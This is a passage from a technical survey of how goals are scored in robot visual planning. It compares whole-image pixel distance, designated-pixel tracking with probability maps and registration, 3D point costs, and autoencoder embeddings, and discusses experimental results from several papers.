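Whole-image pixel distance can specify where the material should go, but not which piece belongs where or which way an object should face.

### Why newer planners stopped predicting pixels

Most 2026 planners that compare embeddings still use the squared difference. Mylonas and Spyropoulos average it with equal weight over 256 image patches of 1,280 numbers each. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) evaluates planners for two public prediction models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, whose standard planning objective is a distance between embeddings. In *DiLA* (2026), Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also predict embeddings, and decode them into pictures only for people to look at. Wu and colleagues' 2024 results on VP2 are the latest covered here in which a planner scores predicted pixels.

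Speed is part of the reason for the move to embeddings. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that planning on embeddings avoids the computation needed to reconstruct pixels. Tian and colleagues found that predicting ten frames for 200 action sequences on one graphics card took 5.63 seconds with FitVid and 220 seconds with a diffusion model. The standard planner in *Search or Scoring?* evaluates 9,000 sequences for each plan. At those speeds, one plan would take about four minutes with FitVid and almost three hours with the diffusion model. A much smaller version of FitVid would need about 13 seconds, and newer hardware would shorten all of these times. The move to embeddings therefore doesn't prove that pixel distance picks worse actions, which the comparisons in later sections test directly.

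### Reaching a distant goal through intermediate images

VP2 satisfies the overlap condition partly by design, because its goals are always reachable within the time limit. *Search or Scoring?* similarly cuts 30-step windows out of demonstrations for its embedding planners and uses the last frame of each as the goal. For longer tasks, the user can supply a series of goal images, each close enough to the one before that the planner can always find actions that reduce the distance to the next goal.

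In the small scene, an object 20 pixels from its goal position is on the plateau, where $S$ = 8 in every direction. Showing the object every three pixels along the way takes seven images, including the final one. When the planner turns to a new image, the object is at most three pixels from its position in that image, so $S$ starts at 6 or less and falls by 2 with each pixel the object moves toward it. The program moves on to the next image when the pixel distance drops below a threshold, so the light and the camera still have to match.

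Intermediate images also help with the arm. With only a final goal image, a robot that leaves its goal pose to push the object incurs a penalty of 208 per step. If the next image shows the arm beside the object, going there reduces the penalty. When the robot has to carry an object from A to B, an image of the gripper closed around the object at A removes the reward for going straight to B without it.

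But the arm still dominates the sum. If the object slips out of the gripper halfway through the sequence, carrying on without it adds at most 8 to the distance, while going back for it can add 200, so the robot will finish the sequence with an empty gripper. Letting the program return to the nearest image doesn't help, because the arm's pose determines which image is nearest. If the program masks the arm before choosing, the nearest image is the one that shows the object where it was dropped, and the robot can resume the task from there.

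The images can come from a recorded demonstration, or a model can generate them. Wu and colleagues trained a version of iVideoGPT that receives the current frames and a goal image and predicts the frames in between. Its predicted paths reached the goal more accurately than those of the version without a goal image, but the researchers show only examples of this and did not use the frames for planning. A generated frame can show something physically impossible, and the planner may then never get close enough to it to move on to the next one.

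The double fold would be a good test of this, since Hoque and colleagues gave the planner only the final image. Adding an image of the first fold would split the task into two single folds, each like the one that succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. If the second fold were as easy as the first, about 16 of 20 double folds would succeed instead of 8. That estimate is optimistic because the second fold starts from cloth that is already folded, and an extra image wouldn't stop the robot from missing a corner.

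## Tracking chosen pixels instead of comparing whole images

A planner can score only the part of the image that matters if the user points it out. In 2016, Finn and Levine had the user click on a point on an object in the robot's camera image, called the designated pixel, and then on the place where that point should end up. The goal is then a pair of image coordinates rather than a photograph, so the robot doesn't have to match an arm pose, background or lighting. To score a candidate action sequence, the planner predicts where the designated pixel will go.

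### Moving a probability map along with the image

The video-prediction models in these systems supply that prediction as a by-product of how they make images. They don't paint each new frame from nothing, but move the contents of the previous one. For every position $x$ in the next frame, the model outputs weights $w_t(x,y)$ that set how much each nearby position $y$ in the current frame contributes:

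$$\hat I_{t+1}(x)=\sum_y w_t(x,y)\,\hat I_t(y)$$

The weights add up to 1, so they can double as probabilities that whatever appears at $x$ came from $y$. The planner therefore keeps a second array the size of the image, a probability map $P_t$, which holds the probability that the designated pixel is at each position. The map starts as 1 at the point the user clicked and 0 everywhere else. At each predicted step, the planner applies the same weights to the map as the model applied to the image:

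$$P_{t+1}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_y w_t(x,y)\,P_t(y)$$

Here $Z$ rescales the map so that it still adds up to 1. The model trains only on the squared error of its predicted images, with no labels for how points move in the videos, but to lower that error it has to move the right pixels in the right direction. Training constrains the weights less on a plain surface, where several different movements produce the same picture.

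The cost that became standard is the expected distance between the designated pixel and its target $g$, summed over the $T$ predicted steps:

$$c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_x P_t(x)\,\lVert x-g\rVert$$

In one example, the designated pixel is 20 pixels to the left of its target and the planner looks three steps ahead. When the robot pushes the object, the model predicts an 80% chance that it slides two pixels and a 20% chance that the gripper slips and the object stays put. Each push towards the target therefore lowers the expected distance by 1.6 pixels.

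| Action sequence | Expected distance after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Cost | Probability of being on the target after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards the target | 18.4 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 50.4 | 0 |
| Miss the object | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Push away from the target | 21.6 | 23.2 | 24.8 | 69.6 | 0 |

The cost ranks the three sequences correctly, although none of them gets near the target. It has no plateau, because every pixel of progress lowers it by the same amount from any distance. Unlike pixel distance, it doesn't reward uncertainty. When the model can't predict the outcome of a push, the map spreads over many positions, but the cost is the average distance from those positions to the target, so it falls only if they are closer on average.

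### The first version of the cost

The last column of the table shows the probability that the designated pixel will be exactly on its target at the end of the horizon, which Finn and Levine's planner maximised. In the example it is zero for all three sequences, because three pushes move the object six pixels at most. If the target were six pixels away, pushing towards it would score 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and the other two sequences would still score 0. This first cost is therefore also flat wherever the target is out of reach within the horizon. For several designated pixels, the planner summed their log probabilities, so a single pixel with no chance of arriving could outweigh all the others.

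The plateau did little harm in Finn and Levine's tests because the targets were close. Over ten pushing tasks, the designated pixel started an average of 5.10 pixels from its target in a 64×64 image, and the planner reduced that distance to 2.52. The best of three simple baselines moved the gripper along the line from the object to the target and reduced the distance to 3.19. Results varied by one to two pixels from task to task, so the planner's lead is modest.

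*Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2017) introduced the expected distance for longer pushes and compared it with the old cost, using the same prediction model for both. Objects started roughly 24 to 31 pixels from their targets. Familiar objects finished an average of 25.9 pixels away with the old cost and 9.2 with the new one. Objects not seen in training finished an average of 24.6 and 17.5 pixels away, respectively. The runs on familiar objects started about seven pixels farther away under the old cost, so the distance gained is a fairer measure. On average, familiar objects moved 5.2 pixels closer to their targets with the old cost and 15 with the new one, while new objects moved 2.1 and 8.3 pixels closer. The standard deviations between runs ranged from 7.4 to 13.7 pixels, so the result for new objects is less certain than the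 result for familiar ones.

### What the cost leaves out

The formula for the expected distance contains no brightness values, so a mug left on the table, a shadow, or the arm adds nothing to it. The robot therefore can't reduce the distance by hiding the mug or returning its arm to the pose in the goal image. The change was meant to fix a problem with planners that compared whole images, which tended to match the arm and leave the object alone.

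Ebert and colleagues found that clutter did no harm as long as the object had a free path to its target. When something stood in the way, the user could mark it with a second designated pixel whose target was its current position. The cost function then added both pixels' distances to their targets, and the planner usually found a way around. Without the second pixel, it didn't, because the model's predictions became very uncertain once the arm pushed one object into another. The cost function also doesn't penalize knocking over an unmarked object.

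The cost no longer plateaus as the object's position changes, but the planner searches over actions, and different actions can still have equal costs. If no sampled sequence makes the gripper touch the object, the designated pixel stays put in every prediction and all the costs are equal. Ebert and colleagues list a version of this among their two main failures. When the target was distant, the planner sometimes sampled no sequence that brought the pixel closer. Drawing more samples helped in some cases but slowed planning.

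### When the arm covers the designated pixel

A typical failure of Finn and Levine's planner occurred when the arm passed in front of the marked object. The estimated position of the designated pixel shifted onto the arm, so the planner then steered the arm to the target instead of the object. In one test, the robot had to leave a can where it was. The arm moved in front of the can, the estimated position shifted, and the arm later bumped into the can.

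This happens because the model builds each predicted frame only from the frame before it. Once the arm covers the object in a prediction, the object's pixels are gone, and the model cannot restore them when the arm moves on. The probability map has the same problem, since its mass moves away with the arm.

Ebert and colleagues added a temporal skip connection, a direct link from the first image to every later prediction:

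$$\hat I_{t+1}=M_0 I_0+\sum_i M_i\,\tilde I_t^{(i)}$$

$I_0$ is the real image at the start of the prediction, and the $\tilde I_t^{(i)}$ are copies of the previous frame, each moved in a different way. The masks $M$ set how much each image contributes to each pixel. When the arm uncovers a patch of table, the model can copy that patch from $I_0$, and the chosen pixel's probability there rises again just after the arm has passed. Using $I_0$ unmoved assumes that a hidden object stays still during the prediction, which is false if the gripper carries or pushes the object while covering it.

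The test for this had the robot push one object past another without disturbing it, in eight arrangements. On objects new to the model, the version with skip connections moved the target 10.6 pixels closer to its goal, compared with 0.83 for the older version without them. On familiar objects the figures were 8.16 and 3.5. Both versions shifted the obstacle by only about one to one and a half pixels, but the older one largely failed to move the target. In the ordinary pushing test, where nothing hid the object, skip connections gave no advantage. On familiar objects, the final distance to the goal was 13.0 pixels with them and 9.2 without, a difference well within the spread between runs.

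### Finding the object again on long pushes

Each time the planner replans, it needs the designated pixel's current position as the starting point for the map. Finn and Levine estimated this position by computing the motion between the last two camera frames. Ebert and colleagues' 2017 system used the model's prediction from the previous step. Neither method uses the point the user clicked to correct the estimate, so errors accumulate. If the estimate drifts by a third of a pixel per step in the same direction, it is off by more than 16 pixels after 50 steps.

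*Robustness via Retrying* (Ebert, Dasari and colleagues, 2018) solved this with registration, which means finding the point in one image that corresponds to a given point in another. Its network $R$ takes two images and outputs a flow map, a displacement for every pixel. The network trained on pairs of frames, each pair taken from one of the robot's own recordings, which had also trained the prediction model. The training program used the network's flow to warp each frame onto the other and penalised the remaining difference in pixel values. The frames started one step apart and were later up to eight steps apart, so the network learned easy matches before hard ones.

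When the robot is at work, the network compares the current image $I_t$ with the start image $I_0$ and, separately, with a goal image $I_g$ in which the user has also marked the point. If the marked points are $d_0$ and $d_g$, the two estimates of the current position are

$$\hat d_{0,t}=d_0+\hat F_{0\leftarrow t}(d_0)\qquad \hat d_{g,t}=d_g+\hat F_{g\leftarrow t}(d_g)$$

For example, if the user clicked on column 12 in the start image and the flow there is nine pixels to the right, the point is now in column 21. To steady the estimate, the program takes the median flow over a small neighbourhood. The network matches the whole image, but the planner uses the flow only around the marked points, so the arm has no influence on the cost. Ebert and colleagues considered using the average length of all the flow vectors as the cost, but rejected it because large items dominate such an average and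 the planner would again match the arm first.

Registration tends to fail when the object is in very different places in the two images. On a long push, the match to the start image gets harder as the object moves away and the match to the goal image gets easier. The program therefore gives each estimate a weight. Let $e_i$ be the difference in colour between the marked pixel in image $i$ and the pixel that the network matched to it. Then

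$$\lambda_i=\frac{1/e_i}{\sum_j 1/e_j}\qquad c=\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the expected distance computed from estimate $i$. If the colour error is 0.1 for the start image and 0.4 for the goal image, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A goal image takes the user more effort than two clicks, but it also makes the position more precise near the end of the task. In principle either image is enough.

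In the experiments, a physical arm pushed objects new to the model. A run counted as a success if the object ended within 15 pixels of its target, about 7.5 centimetres.

| How the planner found the object | 15 cm pushes | 30 cm pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction model's own tracking | 83% | 20% |
| A standard tracker from the OpenCV library | 83% | 45% |
| Learned registration | 83% | 66% |

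A push that starts 15 centimetres away succeeds if it covers half the distance, which leaves little time for errors to build up. On the longer pushes, registration did much better than the model's own tracking. It beat the standard tracker by about four tasks out of 20, which could be chance, and the two performed about equally when the robot could grasp as well as push. Still, the registration network learned without the kind of human-labelled data used to train the standard tracker. In a simulator with 50 block-pushing tasks, registration came fairly close to a version that received the block's true position.

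Knowing where the object is lets the robot try again after a failure. In one demonstration, a person knocked a stuffed animal out of the gripper, and the robot picked it up again and took it to its target. Ebert and colleagues also compared the planner with a scripted controller that used a calibrated camera to grasp at the designated pixel and carry the object to the target. In this test, neither the planner nor the controller used tracking or registration. Over 16 tasks with rigid objects and cloth, the planner succeeded in 12 and the controller in 3.

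### Similar colours, depth and orientation

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the matched pixel's colour agrees with the marked pixel's, so a match on the wrong object can get a high weight. Suppose there are two red cups on the table. Matching from the start image, the network picks the wrong cup, whose colour differs from the marked one by 0.02. Matching from the goal image, it picks the right cup, whose shading has changed by 0.1. The wrong cup then gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that a low colour error doesn't guarantee a correct match when several objects share a colour. Lighting also affects the weights. If the goal photograph was taken in brighter light, even a perfect match to it has a colour error, which lowers its weight when the match is most useful.

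A single camera cannot determine depth, because each position in the image corresponds to a whole line of positions in the room. An object that rises straight up, for example, hardly seems to move when seen from overhead. Ebert and colleagues added a second camera at a different angle and had the user mark the point and its target in both views. Together, the two targets specify one point in three dimensions, so the user could ask the robot to lift an object or set it on a plate. Registration runs separately for each view, and the weights $\lambda$ cover both views. But if the arm hides the object from the side camera, that view's weight falls and the robot loses most of its information about height.

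A single designated pixel also doesn't specify orientation. If the user marks the centre of a stick, every angle of the stick has the same cost. Finn and Levine handled rotation by marking both ends and giving them targets in opposite directions, and the robot learned where to push to turn the object. For a stick 16 pixels long that has to turn a quarter circle around its centre, each end starts 8√2 ≈ 11.3 pixels from its target, so the cost of a predicted frame starts at 22.6 and falls to zero as the stick turns. The method depends on telling the ends apart. If the stick is one colour and registration swaps its ends, the correct pose has a cost of 32 per frame and the reversed pose has a cost of zero. Errors in the prediction model can also prevent rotation. In one test by Finn and Levine, the robot underestimated the mass of an empty bottle and pushed it too close to its centre of mass,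 so the bottle slid along with the arm instead of rotating.

### A moved camera and hidden objects

If someone bumps the camera, registration can still find the object, but the target stays at its old image coordinates. In these experiments, 15 pixels correspond to about 7.5 centimetres. A five-pixel shift therefore moves the target by about 2.5 centimetres, which uses up a third of the success tolerance even if the robot makes no error.

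This problem does not show up in the prediction model's performance. Ebert and colleagues found that the model tolerated viewpoint changes of several centimetres and several degrees, probably because the camera had moved slightly during data collection. At about one pixel per degree, as in the small scene, a five-degree turn shifts the picture by about five pixels, so the robot can push as competently as before but towards the wrong place. A user could also mark a fixed feature, such as a table corner, and move the target by however far that feature has moved in the image. This would remove most of the error if the camera has only turned slightly.

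The object also has to stay visible. Ebert and colleagues call this a main limitation because it rules out tasks such as putting something in a box and closing the lid. A designated pixel specifies one particular place, so they used a success classifier for goals that many arrangements satisfy.

### Tracked points as a reward for learning

Registration in 2018 needed a network trained on the robot's own recordings. General-purpose trackers can now follow many points through a video of almost anything, which makes point tracking practical as a reward for reinforcement learning. *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduced HuDOR, a method that uses such a reward to teach a four-fingered robot hand from a single video of a person doing the task. A human hand and a robot hand look so different that comparing the images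 directly gives a poor reward, but the object should move the same way in both videos.

HuDOR computes the reward in three steps:

1. The user describes the object in words, such as "orange card", and a segmentation model finds it in the first frame of each video.
2. A tracker called CoTracker follows $N$ points on the object through the rest of the video.
3. The program averages the points in each frame and measures how far this average has moved since the first frame. The reward is the negative of the gap between the robot's value and the human's at the same moment.

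In symbols, with $p_i^t$ the position of point $i$ at time $t$,

$$\delta^t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i^t-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i^1\qquad r_t=-\sqrt{(\delta_R^t-\delta_H^t)^2}$$

where $R$ stands for the robot's video and $H$ for the human's. If the person has slid a card 30 pixels to the right by some moment and the robot has slid it 22, the reward depends only on the gap of 8. Because the formula uses displacement, a small sideways shift of the camera between the two videos cancels out. The price is that an object which starts five centimetres to the left should also finish five centimetres to the left, which is wrong for a task with a fixed destination. The comparison also runs moment by moment, so a robot that makes the right movement more slowly gets a lower reward.

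For opening a music box, Guzey and colleagues added a rotation term, the average cross product between each point's current and original offset from the centre. For a flat object that turns by an angle $\theta$ in the image plane, this term is proportional to $\sin\theta$. It works for small turns, but it has the same value at 60 and 120 degrees, and at 180 degrees it is zero, as if the object had not turned. They also rewarded only the last five frames of this task, because a sparser reward worked better.

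The robot starts by replaying the person's fingertip movements. This usually fails because the robot's hand differs from the person's, so reinforcement learning then trains a correction to the replay. After at most an hour of practice per task, the robot picked up a piece of bread in 8 of 10 trials, slid and picked up a card in 7, and opened the music box in 6. The best policy trained only by imitation, on 30 demonstrations, succeeded in 3, 0 and 0 of 10 trials on the same tasks. The robot also slid a sheet of paper 17.3 centimetres, compared with 12 centimetres for the imitation policy.

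One alternative reward passed the frames of both videos through ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on photographs, and scored how well the two sets of features could be paired up. Guzey and colleagues report that HuDOR did 2.1 times as well as common reward functions on three of the tasks. The image-based reward did about as well as HuDOR on paper sliding, where the object fills much of the view and the hand matters less. It failed on the music box, where the camera has to be close and the hands fill much of the picture. This agrees with the arithmetic of area and contrast, although the reward compared features rather than raw pixels, and each task had only ten trials.

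Another alternative matched individual tracked points between the two videos, but its rewards were inconsistent because the tracker chooses points separately in each video. Point 12 may lie on the card's corner in one and at its centre in the other. Averaging the points removes the need for such matches, which the older planners got from registration.

HuDOR still has some of the older limits. It doesn't retry within an episode, and the person's video has to come from the same scene as the robot's. The policies also transferred only partly to new objects, failing on a slippery peg and on a tissue too thin for the thumb to slide.

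### Points in three dimensions

Newer planners score actions the same way, but use points in space instead of pixels. *ParticleFormer* (2025) predicts how a cloud of 3D points will move, including in scenes that combine several materials. Its planner samples action sequences and scores them by the object's distance from a target state, with penalties for collisions and impossible actions.

Huang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *PointWorld*, trained such a model on about two million trajectories, or 500 hours, of real and simulated robot interaction. The input is a colour image with depth, from which the program removes the robot's own pixels using its known shape and joint angles. The model predicts where every remaining point in the scene will go over the next ten steps of 0.1 seconds. A person or a vision-language model picks the set $\mathcal I$ of points that matter and gives each one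 a target $g_i$, and the cost of a predicted state is

$$c=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\lVert p_i-g_i\rVert^2$$

This is the designated-pixel cost in 3D, except that the model predicts one position for each point instead of a probability map, and the cost squares the distance. One point far from its target therefore counts for more than several points that are slightly off.

Three-dimensional targets remove the ambiguity in depth, and enough marked points determine the object's orientation. Huang and colleagues report that one trained model let a physical arm push rigid objects, handle cloth and hinged objects, and use tools, with no demonstrations and from a single captured image. However, the system depends on a calibrated camera, so an unnoticed bump to the camera misaligns the points and their targets with the arm.

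The imbalance between large and small items also arises in training. A robot usually moves only a small part of a scene, so most terms in an ordinary squared error over all the points come from points that never move. Huang and colleagues therefore weight each point by how likely it is to be moving. The model tracks each point only within one prediction, so a planner that takes a fresh image still has to find the task's points again.

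Other methods get the target motion from human recordings or generated videos instead of a user's click. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) trains a model on recordings of people handling objects to predict the object's future states, and uses those predictions as a general reward term for reinforcement learning. The method beat earlier ones on three tasks and worked on different robot hands. Work cited in *3PoinTr* (2026), such as NovaFlow and Dream2Flow, derives object motion from generated videos.

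## Comparisons with embeddings trained on the robot's own images

Tracking requires a person or program to choose the points. A robot can instead keep the goal photograph and compare a compressed version of it with a compressed version of the current camera image. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups compared this approach with using raw pixels. They trained a network, without labels, on the robot's own camera images to turn each image into a short embedding. They then used the negative distance between the current and goal embeddings as the reward.

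### How an autoencoder produces an embedding

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder $e$ turns an image into a vector of perhaps 8 or 50 numbers, and the decoder $d$ turns that vector back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the squared error of the copy, summed over all pixels:

$$\sum_p \bigl(I_p-d(e(I))_p\bigr)^2$$

Eight numbers can't hold 4,096 brightness values, so the encoder has to store whatever most helps the decoder redraw the image. If only the object's position varies between images, two numbers are enough, one for its column and one for its row.

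If the encoder stored those coordinates directly, the embedding distance would fall with every pixel of progress, with no plateau. But the loss doesn't require this, because the decoder can learn any code that gives each position its own vector, even one that puts column 10 next to column 50.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) makes disorderly codes expensive. For each number in the vector, its encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and during training the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The loss has a second term:

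$$\sum_p (I_p-\hat I_p)^2+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\hat I$ is the decoded image, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1, and $\beta$ weights this term. Without it, the encoder could make the noise negligible by shrinking $\sigma$ or placing its codes far apart. After training, the mean serves as the embedding.

Because of the noise, the decoder sometimes draws the picture that belongs to a neighbouring code. The resulting error is smallest when the two pictures show the object in almost the same place, so training favours an encoder that puts column 10 next to column 11, and column 11 next to column 12. Matching up neighbouring columns in this way can put the whole row in order, even though pixel distance gives no direction beyond four pixels. Donoho and Grimes's shortest path along the surface of images works similarly.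 Both methods need images of the positions in between, so the robot's recordings must include them.

The second term also tends to give every number in use a similar spread, so a number that records the object's position can count about as much as one that records the arm's, even though the arm covers 25 times the area. Suppose an ideal embedding holds both positions, measured in pixels. The object is 20 pixels from its goal position, and the arm has to move up to 20 pixels from its goal pose to push it. The embedding distance is 20 if the robot does nothing and at most $\sqrt{20^2+20^2}\approx 28.3$ during the push. With a ten-step push and a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty is 2,000 for doing nothing and at most about 270 for pushing. With pixel distance, the penalties were 800 and 1,989, so the robot left the object alone.

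### A test that changed only the reward

Nair and colleagues' 2018 method, RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), uses a VAE with $\beta=5$, trained on images collected while the robot moves at random. In simulation, the VAE needed 100 images for a task where the arm only had to reach a position and 10,000 for the other tasks. RIG then samples random embeddings as practice goals. The policy takes embeddings as input instead of camera images, and its reward is the negative distance between the current embedding and the goal embedding. When a user supplies a goal photograph, the encoder converts it to an embedding too.

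To isolate the reward, they kept all of this fixed and used three reward functions to train a simulated arm to push a puck. The arm learned faster with embedding distance than with pixel MSE. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison on their other simulated tasks, where embedding distance did at least as well as pixel MSE. They report learning curves averaged over five runs, but no table of final errors.

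The third reward was a weighted embedding distance, which divides each squared difference by the encoder's variance $\sigma^2$. It did much worse than the plain distance. Nair and colleagues suspect that very small variances produced huge rewards, which made learning difficult. In the small scene, this weighting would also restore the arm's advantage. A one-pixel error in the arm's position carries a penalty of 20, so the encoder would record that position with a small $\sigma$, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ would give it a large weight.

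In this test, a practice goal existed only as an embedding, so the program decoded it into a picture and computed the pixel reward by comparing the camera image with that picture. If the decoder leaves out a small object, the object adds 4 to the pixel distance wherever it is, so the reward doesn't depend on where the robot puts it. The test therefore evaluates pixel distance to the VAE's reconstructions, which may be a worse reward than pixel distance to a real photograph.

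In simulation, Nair and colleagues measured how far both the puck and the arm were from their goal positions, so a policy could lower its error by positioning only the arm. The ablation shows that embedding distance is easier to learn from, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the puck.

In the best-known comparison from this work, run on a physical arm, the puck ended an average of 4.5 centimetres from its goal with RIG and 14.9 centimetres with hindsight experience replay using pixel MSE as its reward (standard deviations 2.5 and 5.4 centimetres, 15 trials). How much of that gap is due to the reward is unknown, because the methods also differed in other ways. The baseline gave its policy raw images as input, used real goal images instead of generated ones in training, and relabelled stored steps only with states from the same trajectory.

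Nair and colleagues also tested an ordinary autoencoder, adapting a 2010 method by Lange and Riedmiller. RIG learned much better, and they report that distances in the autoencoder's embedding often failed to produce meaningful behaviour. This agrees with the argument that an ordinary autoencoder's loss doesn't force its codes into a useful order, but the baseline also differed from RIG in how it chose and relabelled goals.

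### Autoencoders against a success classifier

Xie and colleagues compared pixel distance and autoencoder distance with the success classifier described earlier. It can learn a new task from five examples because it has already practised on many others. For each practice task $i$, the program takes a set $D_i^+$ of successful images and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ by one step of gradient descent:

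$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\sum_{o\in D_i^+}L\bigl(1,f(o;\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $f(o;\theta)$ is the predicted probability that image $o$ shows success, $L$ is the classification loss, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The program then tests the adjusted weights $\theta_i'$ on other images of successes and failures from the same task. Training optimizes the starting $\theta$ so that the adjusted weights classify these images well across all the practice tasks.

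A new task needs only successful examples, because the network has learned from the training tasks which differences matter. For arranging objects, there were 122 training tasks, each with about 25 successes and 45 failures. The reward is the predicted probability of success when it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise, which reduces false positives.

The autoencoder was trained on the same images as the classifier, but without the labels, so it tests whether compressing the robot's own images is enough to give a useful distance.

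When navigating the simulated 3D rooms described earlier, the agent succeeded in about 15 of 45 trials with pixel distance, 20 with autoencoder distance and 35 with the classifier. This comparison isolates the reward well because the policy received the agent's position and orientation as input, and the images affected only the reward. The five-trial gap between pixels and the autoencoder could easily be chance, but the classifier's lead is too large for that. However, the classifier had seen every target object during practice, and only the combinations of objects and their positions were new.

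A simulated gripper had to bend a rope of pearls into a given shape, with five example images for each of 30 tasks. Xie and colleagues aligned the centres of the final and goal ropes, then measured the average distance between matching pearls.

| Reward | Median error | Middle half of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
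| Success classifier | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| True pearl positions | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

The autoencoder did no better than raw pixels on this task. Xie and colleagues call pixel distance reasonably good here and attribute that to clean simulated images with a fixed background. They expected it to do worse on real images. Even in simulation, the median error with pixel distance was more than three times that with the true positions.

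The classifier did better partly because the task depended only on the rope's shape. In its practice data, the successful examples of a shape varied in rope colour and position on the table, so the classifier could learn that only the shape mattered. Neither distance can learn this, and both penalise a correct shape in the wrong part of the table. The classifier's remaining errors mostly came from the learner finding states with the wrong shape that the classifier scored highly.

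On a physical arm, the planner had to put two objects into a given relative position. It was tested on 20 tasks with objects that the classifier hadn't seen. Further tests added distractors or required two arrangements in a row, for which the planner used one classifier until its output indicated success, then switched to the next.

Xie and colleagues show the success rates only in a bar chart, where the classifier did substantially better on average than pixel distance or autoencoder distance. Planners using either distance moved the arm toward its pose in an example image, so the autoencoder did not fix arm matching. In the single-arrangement tests, the planner or its predictions caused about half of the classifier's failures. Xie and colleagues estimate that the same planner could complete at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable score.

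### Why the arm and background get into the embedding

An autoencoder's training loss sums over pixels, so the weighting by area that makes pixel distance a poor reward also determines what the embedding records. Suppose the arm and the object in the small scene can each be anywhere in the frame. If the embedding omits the object, the decoder minimizes the loss by drawing the average picture, which leaves an error of about 4. Omitting the arm's position leaves an error of about 86. Even after the embedding has recorded the arm, making its position one pixel more accurate reduces the error by up to 20, five times the reduction from recording the object.

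In a VAE, the second term also penalizes the information that the embedding carries about the image. Averaged over many images, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is at least as large as that information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Recording which of 3,721 possible positions the object is in takes $\ln 3{,}721 \approx 8.2$ nats. The upright arm has 1,375 possible positions, so recording its position takes 7.2 nats.

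Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, trained VAEs with two different weights on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. Their version of RIG averaged the squared error over the image and used a weight of 0.001, which is equivalent to about 4.1 per nat when the error is summed over all 4,096 pixels. For a second VAE, which scored a planner's predictions, they used a weight of 0.00001.

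| Item | Error if left out | Price of recording it, weight 0.001 | Price, weight 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 86 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Object | 4 | 34 | 0.3 |

With the larger weight, a perfectly trained VAE would record the arm and ignore the object. This also holds for colour images, which can triple the errors in the first column, because 12 is still less than 34. With the smaller weight, the VAE would record both, so the embedding distance would depend on the object but also on the arm.

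If the VAE encodes only the arm, its reward scores the finished state no better than a state with the arm in its goal pose and the object untouched. Pixel distance is better in this respect because it gives the finished state the best score.

The VAE's decoder can memorise a constant background, but a changing one uses up part of the embedding. If the room's brightness varies by about 0.05 from one recording to the next, leaving brightness out of the embedding adds about 10 to the squared error, more than leaving out the object does. A single number can remove most of that error, so the VAE will tend to encode brightness before the object, and the embedding distance will then change when a cloud passes.

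### Evidence that reconstruction favours the wrong content

*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) tested models that predict future images, trained with the simulator's own reward instead of a goal image. It placed simulated running and hopping robots in front of a 16×16 grid of random colours. The grid changed with the time step and the robot's previous action, so a model could learn to predict it perfectly, but the grid was useless for choosing actions.

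DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, reproduced the grid accurately but reconstructed the robot poorly or replaced it with background. Three methods designed to resist distraction, including the one by Fu and colleagues, also performed badly. An algorithm that trains its image encoder through the reward, without reconstructing images, lost much less performance.

Hutson and colleagues kept the reconstruction loss but changed how it weighted each pixel. They measured how strongly the policy's action depended on each pixel, averaged this over each object that a segmentation model found, and used the average as the weight. They kept one tenth of the weight uniform so that the model still learned something about the rest of the scene. They report about twice the robustness of earlier methods on the difficult backgrounds, though results varied considerably between their three training runs.

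This repair would be harder to use with goal images, because the weights come from a policy that has learned from a correct reward. If the reward comes from an embedding that ignores the object, the policy will depend mainly on the arm, and the weights will make the model emphasize the arm too.

More recent results agree. Fechner and colleagues (2026) built models that infer the actions between video frames, and measured how well a linear function could recover the true actions from the inferred ones. When they added distractors to the movement tasks, the function's error rose from 0.30 to 0.51 of the variance in the true actions with a loss on the full image, but stayed at about 0.21 with a loss masked to count only the agent's pixels. In the robot-arm tasks, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.31 with the full-image loss and from 0.08 to 0.09 with the masked loss.

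The background also used up capacity. With the masked loss, a vector of 64 numbers recovered the true actions as well as a vector of 256 did without the mask. Even with the masks shrunk or grown by up to three pixels, the error stayed below that of the three other methods that used no action labels. These experiments were about actions inferred from video, not distances to a goal, but the loss is the same squared pixel error used to train an autoencoder's embedding.

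### Removing the arm before computing the embedding

If the loss records whatever fills the image, one remedy is to change the image. Wang and colleagues did this in ROLL by building the embedding from a picture that contains only the objects. The method needs no prior information about them:

1. The robot moves at random in an empty scene while the camera records 2,000 images. A standard background-subtraction program learns what stays still, so whatever remains in these images must be the robot.
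2. Those labels train a second network to recognise the robot's pixels.
3. When objects are present, the program removes the background and the robot, and a VAE encodes what is left.

ROLL uses this object-only embedding for the reward and the goal. The policy also receives an embedding of the full image, because controlling the arm requires information about where it is.

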